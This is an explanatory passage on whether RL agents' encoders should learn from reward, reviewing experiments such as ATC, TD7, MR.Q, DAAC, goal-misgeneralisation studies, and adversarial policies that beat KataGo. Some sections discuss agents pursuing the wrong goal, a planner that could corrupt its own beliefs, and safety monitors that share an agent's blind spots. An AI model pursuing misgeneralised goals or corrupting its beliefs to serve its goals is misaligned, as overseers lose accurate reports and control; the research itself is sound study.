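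Robots run into the same problem with small objects, which play the role of $x_2$ when the robot has to pick them up. *FOCUS* (2025) compares a world model that represents each object separately with Dreamer's single representation. In scenes with a can or a banana on a table, Dreamer's reconstructions showed only a cloudy patch in place of the object. Dreamer struggled especially with small objects that had little contrast with the background, since these add little to the loss.

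### Encoders that get no reward gradient

Stooke and colleagues tested an encoder fully isolated from reward gradients across a wide range of visual tasks. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), randomly shifts the images and trains the encoder with a contrastive loss to match each frame with one from a few steps later. The loss uses neither rewards nor actions. The agent learns its policy and values from the encoder's output, and a stop-gradient prevents this learning from changing the encoder.

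On six simulated control tasks, the isolated encoder matched or outperformed end-to-end training. The gain was clearest when reward was rare, as in a version of Cartpole that gives no reward until the pole is upright. In a three-dimensional game of laser tag, an agent early in training often sees opponents but rarely tags one. The end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero, while ATC learned useful features just from seeing opponents.

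Training the encoder with ATC alone, without reward gradients, worked less well on Atari. It matched end-to-end training in five of eight games but fell behind in the other three, most clearly in Breakout and Space Invaders. Using ATC as an auxiliary loss alongside the reward gradient improved the results in these games. In Space Invaders, it also helped to pretrain the encoder with ATC on 100,000 steps of random play and then train it on reward alone.

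A second experiment suggests that the contrastive loss was not the whole problem in Breakout. Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder to convergence on recorded play by partly trained agents, froze it, and trained a new agent on top. The new agent performed as well as one trained end to end. ATC can therefore learn the features that Breakout requires if it has good data from the start, whereas an encoder that learns during play must at first learn from what a beginner sees. The two experiments also differ in how long the encoder trained, so the data may not explain the entire gap.

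In a maze with a rarely visible goal, plain ATC did slightly worse than end-to-end training. Stooke and colleagues then sampled frames for the contrastive loss with probability

$$p\propto 1+R_{\text{abs}},$$

where $R_{\text{abs}}$ is the discounted sum of the absolute rewards that followed. A frame with $R_{\text{abs}}=9$ thus appears ten times as often as a frame with no reward after it. With this change, ATC beat end-to-end training. The encoder still received no reward gradient, but reward now chose some of its lessons.

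Choosing the data in this way does not always make the encoder keep a small feature. In the bottleneck example, suppose that $x_2$ follows a normal distribution and that training samples states in proportion to the size of their value, $|x_2|$. The variance of $x_2$ in the training data then doubles to 2, but the variance of $x_1$ is 4, so the encoder still drops $x_2$.

### Letting the value gradient back in

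ATC's comparison replaces one loss with another. A more direct test keeps the prediction loss and only removes the stop-gradient. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, ran it with TD7, an agent that controls simulated robots from measurements such as joint angles instead of images. TD7's encoder learns by self-prediction, and neither the value loss nor the policy loss reaches it. In the end-to-end versions, the value loss also trains the encoder, and the weight in the table multiplies the self-prediction loss. The scores are averages over ten runs of a million steps:

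| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD7, isolated encoder | 17,123 | 3,361 | 5,718 | 8,605 | 7,381 |
| End-to-end, weight 0.1 | 16,186 | 1,820 | 5,013 | 6,601 | 5,076 |
| End-to-end, weight 1 | 15,775 | 1,779 | 4,882 | 6,604 | 5,880 |
| End-to-end, weight 10 | 16,472 | 1,534 | 4,900 | 6,626 | 5,279 |
| TD3, no learned embedding | 10,574 | 3,226 | 3,946 | 3,942 | 5,165 |

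Isolating the encoder from reward gradients gave the highest score on every task. On Hopper, the end-to-end versions did much worse than TD3, the simpler agent that TD7 builds on.

Changing the weight a hundredfold made little difference, though. In the bottleneck example the outcome depends entirely on the weight, so competition for limited capacity is probably not what hurt these agents. Instability is a more likely cause, because the value of a state changes whenever the policy does. Another of the paper's tests fits this explanation. Scores fell on all five tasks when the encoder had to predict an embedding that included the agent's next action, which also changes with the policy. Adding the immediate reward as a target, which doesn't depend on the policy in this way, had little effect.

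TD7 also lets the heads learn from reward without relying only on the encoder. They receive the raw measurements alongside the learned features, because features trained on dynamics may lack something the heads need. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the raw state and action from the value head's inputs, the score on Hopper dropped from 3,361 to 2,268, while the score on Ant hardly changed. The result therefore supports isolating the encoder from reward gradients when the heads can get what it omits from the raw measurements, but it doesn't show that the learned features are always enough on their own.

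DreamerV3's representation normally gets gradients from reconstruction and from reward and value prediction. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients, while all the heads kept learning. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, so the features those tasks required must mostly have been ones that reconstruction captures anyway.

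Reconstruction is not necessarily the best prediction loss, because it can make the agent focus on irrelevant visual detail. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, which drops reconstruction to avoid this. Earlier versions without reconstruction consistently did worse on hard benchmarks than versions with it, but Dreamer-CDP does as well.

### Isolated from value, but not from reward

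Some encoders described as decoupled from reinforcement learning still learn from reward. The encoder in MR.Q, introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), learns to predict the next features, the immediate reward and whether the episode ends. Stop-gradients prevent the value and policy losses from training the encoder, and the value and policy heads do not receive the raw input.

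The paper justifies this with a bound. If the features are fixed and the value is a weighted sum of them, the error in value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\big(\epsilon_r+w_{\max}\,\epsilon_z\big),$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the error in predicted reward, $\epsilon_z$ the total error in the predicted next features, and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight in the value head. An encoder that supports both predictions well therefore supports good values without ever receiving a value gradient. The guarantee is loose, since with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward error of just 0.01 allows a value error of 1. MR.Q itself uses a nonlinear value head, which the bound doesn't cover.

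Fujimoto and colleagues also trained MR.Q's encoder end to end with the value function, without the prediction losses. Performance fell on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Change | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | −0.56 | TD3's score |
| DeepMind Control, measurements | −0.19 | maximum score |
| DeepMind Control, images | −0.07 | maximum score |
| Atari | −0.78 | human-level score |

This experiment removes the prediction losses and lets the value gradient into the encoder at the same time, so it cannot show whether adding a value gradient to the prediction losses would help or hurt. It does show that the prediction losses are useful, as the results with auxiliary losses already suggested.

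Reward prediction affects which features an encoder keeps through a bottleneck much as a value gradient does. If $x_2$ determines the immediate reward, a large enough weight on reward prediction makes the encoder keep $x_2$ and drop $x_1$. MR.Q blocks value gradients from reaching the encoder, which protects it from targets that move with the policy, but reward prediction can still make the encoder favour features that matter for reward.

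In *Beyond Isolation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder of this kind on 18 difficult control tasks, with soft actor-critic as the base agent. On its own, the encoder made the agent worse, particularly at locomotion. It helped once the heads had a more stable architecture with layer normalisation and skip connections. Also passing the raw state and action to the heads, as TD7 does, raised performance by a further 24.72% in locomotion and 11.51% in manipulation.

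Zhao and colleagues attribute the last gain to more stable information flow. It could equally come from giving the heads direct access to information that the encoder had dropped. Probing for the missing variables could distinguish between these explanations. Either way, heads that depend entirely on an isolated encoder seem to be at a disadvantage.

### A fast encoder and a slow head

If moving targets are the problem, another remedy is to keep sending the reward gradient to the encoder but train the value head more slowly. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called SCORER, named after Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The value head is the leader and has a low learning rate, while the encoder is the follower and has a high one. Each treats the other's weights as fixed during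 its own update.

The encoder minimises the variance of the TD errors in a batch instead of their average square. If every error in the batch is 2, the average square is 4 but the variance is 0, so the encoder receives no gradient. The head can correct a shared error by shifting all its predictions, so the encoder needs to change only when the errors differ between states.

SCORER more than tripled DQN's score on a small version of Breakout and raised it on Space Invaders, but made almost no difference on two other games. With PQN, a stronger baseline, it improved scores on two of five full Atari games and matched the baseline on the other three. When the roles were reversed so that the encoder led, performance fell well below that of ordinary end-to-end training. Giving the encoder of an ordinary DQN a higher learning rate produced part of SCORER's benefit, which agrees with Tang and Munos's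 earlier finding that faster heads usually hurt DQN.

SCORER makes reward-driven learning steadier but does not broaden what the encoder learns. The only targets in its loss are reward and value, so SCORER's encoder, like DQN's, is not trained to represent the colour of a wall that never affects either.

### Convenient beliefs

All these experiments measure scores, but another argument for isolating the encoder concerns accuracy. If reward helps train an agent's beliefs, they may become convenient instead of true, much as people sometimes explain a problem away because that is more pleasant than solving it.

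In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Demski bases the argument on where training signals come from. A system that learns to predict receives the correct answer after each prediction, because it observes what happened. When a system learns to act, it observes only what followed the action it chose, not what the alternatives would have led to or which of its earlier actions deserves the credit.

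Demski conjectures that learning to act requires two levels. The first learns to make predictions, including how much reward to expect, and the second learns a policy from them. An actor-critic agent has this structure. Training the predictions for practical success as well could corrupt the signal that the policy learns from.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a historical example of such corruption. In John Holland's classifier systems, from the 1970s, small rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves, and this proved hard to prevent.

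The same thing could happen in a neural network if MR.Q's policy loss also trained its encoder. Apart from a small penalty, this loss is $-Q(z,\pi(z))$, so minimising it trains the policy to choose actions with a higher predicted value. Suppose a robot stands at the top of a staircase, where its true value is 0.2, but the encoder gives this state the features of a flat floor, with a value of 1. The policy loss would fall from −0.2 to −1 although the robot is no safer, so a policy gradient that reached the encoder would push it towards this mistake. MR.Q uses a stop-gradient to prevent this.

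A value loss penalises the mistake. When the robot falls and its return is 0.2, predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0.64. Value gradients train the encoder to help predict one quantity accurately, so the risk is that it may leave out whatever that quantity doesn't depend on. Wishful thinking requires a gradient that favours high predictions over correct ones. The case for blocking policy gradients that do this is therefore much stronger than the case for blocking value gradients.

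One objection to Demski's essay was that learning to act does not strictly need a separate predictor. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Errors in assigning credit average out over many attempts. Demski came to see this as a plausible counterexample, though the method is noisy and may need situations to recur often.

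Demski also raises a difficulty with strict separation. A predictor with limited resources has to concentrate on what is important, and that depends on practical goals. The bottleneck example illustrates this, since an encoder trained without reward uses its only feature to represent $x_1$. One response is to let practical goals influence what the predictor attends to but not what it concludes. ATC's sampling rule in the maze comes close to this, because reward determines how often the encoder trains on a frame but not which match is correct.

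An agent that pursues reward in its actions and accuracy in its beliefs resembles two agents with different goals. Another worry is that, if the agent can modify itself, the first might have reason to interfere with the second. One reader compared their own system of beliefs to a pocket calculator, which serves its owner's goals without needing to share them, but conceded that a sufficiently capable planner with any influence over its beliefs could corrupt them if doing so served its goals. Demski suggested that it would help if the predictor had reliable information about what the planner was doing, since it could then allow for attempts to fool it.

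Not all theories of rational agents separate beliefs from goals, either. In one theory, agents have hypotheses that describe the world only partly, and their rule for updating beliefs depends on their utility function.

Demski calls the two-level argument intuitive and conjectural, and none of the experiments on isolation tested it. One could test it by training the same measurement head, say for the distance to the nearest stairs, on an isolated encoder and on one that receives policy gradients. Larger errors with the second encoder would show that it had lost information. Errors biased towards the safer-looking answer would support the stronger claim.

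### Reward's other routes

Even with a stop-gradient, reward still affects the encoder through the policy, which determines the observations the encoder is trained on. In the bottleneck example, suppose $x_2$ is the angle of a pole that the agent learns to balance. As the agent improves, the pole moves less, and the variance of $x_2$ might fall from 1 to 0.25. This raises the value that $\beta$ must exceed for the encoder to keep $x_2$ from 3 to 15. Success at the task can thus reduce the weight that a reconstruction loss gives to the most important variable. Mixing in older or random experience counteracts this, but the designer has to choose how much to include.

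Reward also continues to train the heads. If the representation has room for both features, a value head trained on $x_2$ learns a weight of zero for $x_1$. A probe can still read $x_1$ from the representation, but the agent acts as if it were absent. Most heads also have several layers, the first of which is in effect another encoder trained by reward alone. Isolation preserves information in the encoder's output, where a new head can use it, but the existing heads may continue to ignore it.

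## What happens when the environment changes?

A change in the environment can hurt an agent if a feature that the encoder never learned starts to matter, or if a feature that predicted reward in training stops predicting it.

Suppose a robot has to find a charging station behind one of two doors. In training, the station was always behind the green door, which also had a star on it, and the robot learned to find it every time. Now the robot moves to one of two new buildings:

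- In the first building, the station is still behind the green door, but half of the time there is a puddle in front of it. The training building was always dry, and the encoder gives wet and dry floors the same features, so the robot slips on every puddle.
- In the second building, the floor is dry and the star still marks the right door, but the colours are random. The robot keeps choosing the green door.

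Its success rate falls from 100% to 50% in both buildings, so the score does not reveal which problem the robot has.

A probe can detect the missing feature. In the first building, a probe for wetness does no better than guessing. In the second, suppose that probes can read both the colour and the star. The encoder then has what it needs, and an intervention can show which of the two features the robot uses. Let $c$ be 1 if the green door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, let $s$ be the same for the star, and suppose the policy head goes left with probability

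$$\sigma(4c+0.2s),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When the colour and the star are both on the left, the robot goes left 98.5% of the time. Changing only $c$ in the representation lowers this to 2%, while changing only $s$ lowers it to 97.8%. The robot follows the colour, although the star is just as easy to read from the representation. Retraining the policy head would fix this, but it could not make up for the missing wetness feature.

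The two failures can also occur together, for example if gradient starvation had caused the encoder to drop the star. The earlier cautions about failed probes and interventions also apply here.

### Predicting value can require details of the level

A value loss can push the encoder towards features that fail in new environments. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with the same scene, except that the background is black in one and blue in the other. Moving right is the best action in both. But a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the only reward, 10 points, comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene has a value of $10\times0.99^{24}=7.9$ in the black level and $10\times0.99^{50}=6.1$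 in the blue one.

A policy loss lets the encoder merge the two scenes, but a value loss penalises this because the best shared prediction, 7.0, is off by 0.9 in each level. The end of the level is not visible from the start, so the encoder can remove this error only by using the background. This works on the training levels, but in a new level the background does not predict the length. If the policy head shares the encoder, it may learn to depend on the background too.

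Giving the policy and the value separate encoders is not enough. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents with this design learned far worse, and on many Procgen games showed no progress at all. Policy gradients are sparse and noisy, so the policy's encoder needs some other training signal. Raileanu and Fergus use the advantage for this. In their method DAAC, one network learns only values, and a separate policy network maximises

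$$J_\pi+\alpha_s S_\pi-\alpha_a\big(A_\theta(s,a)-\hat A\big)^2.$$

$J_\pi$ is PPO's policy objective and $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus. The last term trains the policy network to predict the advantage $\hat A$, which comes from the value network's estimates.

The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the value by 1%, which is 0.08 in the black level and 0.06 in the blue one. These reductions differ by only 0.02, while the values differ by 1.8. This was Raileanu and Fergus's intuition for predicting the advantage, though they have no firm theoretical argument for it.

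Their second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about time from the policy's encoder. A discriminator network receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first one came earlier. The encoder is trained to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log D-\tfrac12\log(1-D),$$

which is lowest when $D=0.5$, meaning that the discriminator can only guess.

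Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on the full range of levels. In these scores, 100 is PPO's result:

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC (data augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC and IDAAC had the best test scores on this benchmark in 2021. PPG also separates the two networks but still sends some value gradients into the policy network. It scored highest on the training levels but lower than DAAC on the test levels, as one would expect if value gradients encourage memorisation. The gain from IDAAC's extra loss is well within the variation between runs.

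An ablation on four games gives more direct evidence. Test performance fell when the policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage, even though the agent still had a separate value network. An ordinary shared network with advantage prediction added did not match DAAC either.

Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and better test scores. This correlation is weaker evidence, because adding levels makes values harder to memorise and would probably improve the policy anyway.

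### Competent agents with the wrong target

An agent sometimes keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often missing the coin.

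This behaviour alone does not show whether the encoder had discarded information about the coin or the policy head did not use it. Either way, running to the end of the level had earned full reward in training.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies more systematically what agents pursue after training. The agents receive an image of an 8-by-8 maze and learn with PPO to reach an object such as a red cross. Reaching it gives a reward of 1, and any other step gives −0.1. The training objects had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

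They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one training stage and 96 with two, or 108 in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

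The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as $\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)$. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half right.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, as earlier work on convolutional networks would suggest. The cross had the strongest effect of all features. Black had the weakest, perhaps partly because the maze walls are also black.

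Agents also continued to favour features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned a weaker preference for the second object's other feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training objects. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list $w$ of ten numbers. If $\phi$ lists an object's colour and shape, the object's value to the agent is

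$$v=\phi\cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how quickly the agent learns to pursue each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. The probability of reaching the object when it is alone in the maze is $p=\sigma(v)$.

The model then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to increase

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at $p=0.5$. Without this second term, $v$ would keep growing. The gradient is

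$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^\top\phi,$$

so learning stops once $v=1/\tau$. Each stage therefore moves $w$ in a fixed direction, $S^\top\phi$, until the current training object reaches this value. The next stage starts from wherever the last one ended.

The fitted values in the paper make it possible to work through an example. With $\tau=0.698$, learning stops at $v=1.43$. Assuming that all values start at zero and every stage runs to the end, the model gives:

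| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. After both stages, the cross keeps most of its value, red has gained value, and the diamond has less than it would have without the first stage. The red cross has a value of 1.86 and the red diamond 1.43. The model therefore predicts that this agent will choose the red cross in about 60% of the mazes where it reaches either object, although its most recent training rewarded only the diamond.

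To test the model, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model predicted behaviour better than the simpler alternatives they tried. It also worked for two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters less overall than the example might suggest.

The experiments used one network design, one algorithm, one kind of maze and one run per training sequence. More importantly, Brown and Young measured the agents' choices, not their encoders, so the ten numbers need not correspond to anything inside the network. The lasting preference for crosses could come from an encoder that still represents crosses strongly, from a policy head that still responds to them, or from both. A weak preference for black objects also does not show that the encoder represents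 black poorly.

### Making rare levels count

If the coin is always at the end of the level, the agent gets the same reward whether it pursues the coin or the end. Only levels where the coin is somewhere else can correct an agent that pursues the wrong one, and ordinary training may contain very few. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls these "distinguishing levels" and studies how to give them more weight.

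Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the wrong goal counts as a success. For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and an agent that runs to the end scores 0 on these and 1 on all others. Its average score is 0.99, which is good enough if training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. But the agent will score 0 if every level is distinguishing after deployment.

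The small share of distinguishing levels also limits what the encoder learns. In the example, a feature for the coin's position reduces the loss on only 1% of the levels, so its average gradient is about a hundredth of what it would be if all levels were distinguishing.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

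where $\theta$ is the level. Minimax training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

An adversary choosing levels for the agent that runs to the end would pick only distinguishing levels, which raises the agent's regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

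They tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests, and a misgeneralising agent collects more keys than it needs. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents generalised correctly only if about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

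The adversarial methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. Two of them, PLR and ACCEL, store levels with high regret and train on them again, and ACCEL also makes small edits to these levels. In the corner task, all the adversarial methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, provided it was given the true best return for each level.

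In practice, the best possible return on a level is usually unknown. When ACCEL estimated it with the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The agent rarely did well on distinguishing levels in that task, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary missed them. The method also can't help if the simulator never produces a distinguishing level, and the reward must still be correct in these unusual levels.

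### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, the rules and the objective stay the same, but a new opponent can create positions that were rare in training. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, much like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in 97.3% of games. In those games KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs for superhuman play.

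The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell only to 72%. A human expert learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

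Auxiliary losses did not prevent this failure. Besides its policy and value heads, KataGo has heads that predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Ownership depends on which stones survive, so the ownership head is trained to predict what KataGo gets wrong about the ring. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play and come in a vast number of variants, so self-play provides too few examples for the network to learn them well.

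Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own. Since December 2022, a small share of its training games has started from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds of training against adversaries that adapted each time. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. They then trained a new adversary against each program:

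| Repair | New adversary's win rate (65,536 positions searched per move) |
|---|---|
| ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| nine rounds of adversarial training | 42% |
| vision transformer | 78% |

The first two repairs worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. But the new adversaries still won by capturing rings. The rings varied in size, location or the stones inside, but these changes made little difference to a human player.

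Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In games that started from positions already containing a ring, the original adversary won 23.91% of the time against this network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. But the researchers did not train a new adversary against their network, and newly trained adversaries defeated all three of the other repairs. Both of the networks they compared had learned from human games instead of through reinforcement learning.

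### Is a feature missing?

Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, but they infer this from how the programs play. The available evidence on KataGo's features suggests that the truth is more complicated.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. A ring of stones was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the fate of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. These channels did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. Training on ring positions also changed these channels.

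So KataGo's features distinguish a complete ring from a broken one. In these pairs, they may respond too strongly to the difference, which should not affect the evaluation. This looks more like a misleading feature than a missing one, but the network could still lack the information it needs most, whether the opponent can capture the ring. Wang and colleagues also caution that the channels in layer 26 may be a symptom of an error in earlier layers.

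The network may be miscounting a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. A group with no liberties is captured. *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* hypothesizes, without direct evidence, that the network follows the connected stones without keeping track of where it has already been. This works for groups with ends, but on a ring it could count the same liberties repeatedly and make the group look safer than it is. The hypothesis fits the test positions in *Go has been un-solved*, where KataGo misjudged surrounding groups only if they linked back to themselves. Convolution cannot be the whole explanation, because the vision transformer also failed.

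Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that exploits another weakness of KataGo, its handling of the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. When KataGo's developer changed the superko rule in the network's input for these positions, the predictions stayed the same. The network therefore does not use the rule there, but this test does not show whether the encoder dropped the rule or the later layers ignore it.

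Ju and colleagues ran a probe for a different pattern, the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and the outcome can depend on a stone far away. They froze each network and trained a new head to predict whether the group would escape. On a set with equal numbers of escapes and captures, the head was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. This suggests that the convolutional network's features contain little usable information about ladders, but it doesn't show the same for rings.

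So nobody has shown that a missing feature causes the ring weakness. A similar probe could test whether KataGo's frozen layers encode that a ring is about to be captured, using kinds of rings absent from the probe's training data. Researchers could then copy the unusual channels from a position with a broken ring into the matching position with a complete one. If KataGo's evaluation became correct, the network already had the information it needed and those channels were distorting its evaluation. If the probe failed at every layer and copying the channels made no difference, a missing feature would be the more likely cause.

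## What happens when the objective changes?

When only the objective changes, observations look the same as they did in training, and a frozen encoder gives them the same features. But the new objective may depend on differences between states that didn't matter for the old one.

### The limit for a frozen encoder

Suppose a designer freezes the encoder $\phi$ and trains a new head $h$ on top of it. In state $s$ the head outputs $h(\phi(s))$. So for any two states,

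$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;h(\phi(s_1))=h(\phi(s_2)).$$

This proof holds for every head, regardless of its size or how much data it trains on. If the two states are equally common and their correct outputs are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the head minimizes its squared error by outputting the average of the two, which leaves an error of $\big((y_1-y_2)/2\big)^2$.

In the game with the lamp, an encoder trained on the original rewards could leave the lamp out. Now suppose a new objective subtracts 0.5 if the game ends with the lamp on. The agent starts at A, where Go pays 0.9 and ends the game, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off:

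| Lamp at the start | Go | Press, then Go |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.9 | $0.9\times(0.9-0.5)=0.36$ |
| on | $0.9-0.5=0.4$ | $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ |

The best policy goes at once if the lamp is off and presses first if it is on, for an average of $(0.9+0.81)/2=0.855$. An agent whose encoder omits the lamp has to treat both cases alike. Going at once gives it $(0.9+0.4)/2=0.65$. Pressing first takes an extra step and leaves the lamp just as likely to be on, so the average drops to 0.585. Each further press lowers it again, so 0.65 is the maximum, and retraining the heads cannot raise it.

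A head can get around this limit by taking the missing information from an earlier layer or from the raw observation, as the heads of TD7 do. If the lamp were always off at the start, a recurrent head that received the agent's past actions could also work out whether the lamp was on by counting the presses, but the lamp's starting state is random.

The proof does not cover features that differ only slightly, but these can still be hard for a value head to use. If the lamp changes one feature by 0.001 and the value by 0.5, the value head's output must change 500 times as fast as the feature. Such a steep function is hard to learn, and a little noise in the feature would hide the lamp's effect.

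### Penalties and probes

Designers often try to prevent a side effect by adding a penalty for it to the reward. The new objective in the lamp game is such a penalty. The agent receives it, but without a lamp feature the value head can only learn the average penalty for going from A, which is 0.25.

Raising the penalty makes the blind agent's behaviour worse. With a penalty of 2, going at once is worth $(0.9-1.1)/2=-0.1$ on average, while pressing forever is worth 0, so its best policy is never to finish the game. An agent that can see the lamp still averages 0.855, because it never incurs the penalty. A strong penalty that depends on a feature the encoder doesn't represent can therefore teach an agent to avoid its task instead of the side effect.

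A probe is also a head, so the same proof applies to it. If the encoder merges the lamp's two settings, a probe for the lamp's setting is right half the time. A safety monitor that takes only the agent's representation as input would therefore miss the same side effects that the agent misses. A monitor with its own encoder would not have this problem.

### Letting the encoder relearn

If the encoder keeps training, it can begin to represent the lamp. The blind agent predicts 0.65 for going from A, but the actual reward is 0.9 or 0.4, so the errors are +0.25 and −0.25. As in the two-room example, errors with opposite signs push the features of the two states apart.

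The agent gets these errors only by ending games with the lamp on, so if the side effect is a broken vase or an injured person, accidents must happen before the encoder learns to represent it. Rare side effects also give a weak signal. If the lamp starts on in only 1% of games, the error from ignoring it, averaged over all games, is about a twenty-fifth of what it is when the lamp is on half the time. The agent must also try pressing, which its old policy never did. A network that lost capacity during its first training may learn the new feature slowly.

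Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, compared relearning with a frozen encoder that had never depended on reward. They trained the encoder on 100,000 steps of random movement by simulated robots. Its losses were reconstruction, prediction of the next state and inverse dynamics. They then reversed the sign of the reward and trained only new policy and value heads. The comparison agents used A3C, an actor-critic method, and either continued from the network trained on the old reward or started from scratch. These are the scores on the original reward, so lower is better:

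| Agent | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| frozen encoder, new heads | −86.3 | −908 |
| A3C, continued from the old reward | 0.6 | −11.8 |
| A3C from scratch | −4.6 | 2.2 |

With the same amount of experience, the agents that could change their encoders hardly learned the reversed task. But A3C was a weak baseline even on Ant's original reward, where it scored 24.3 and the method with the pretrained encoder scored 508. The old and new rewards also depend on the same quantities, mainly the robot's speed and the size of its actions, so the new task did not require a feature that the old reward had ignored. The experiment shows that a good frozen encoder can beat relearning, but it does not measure how long an agent takes to recover a lost feature.

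### From two rooms to lava

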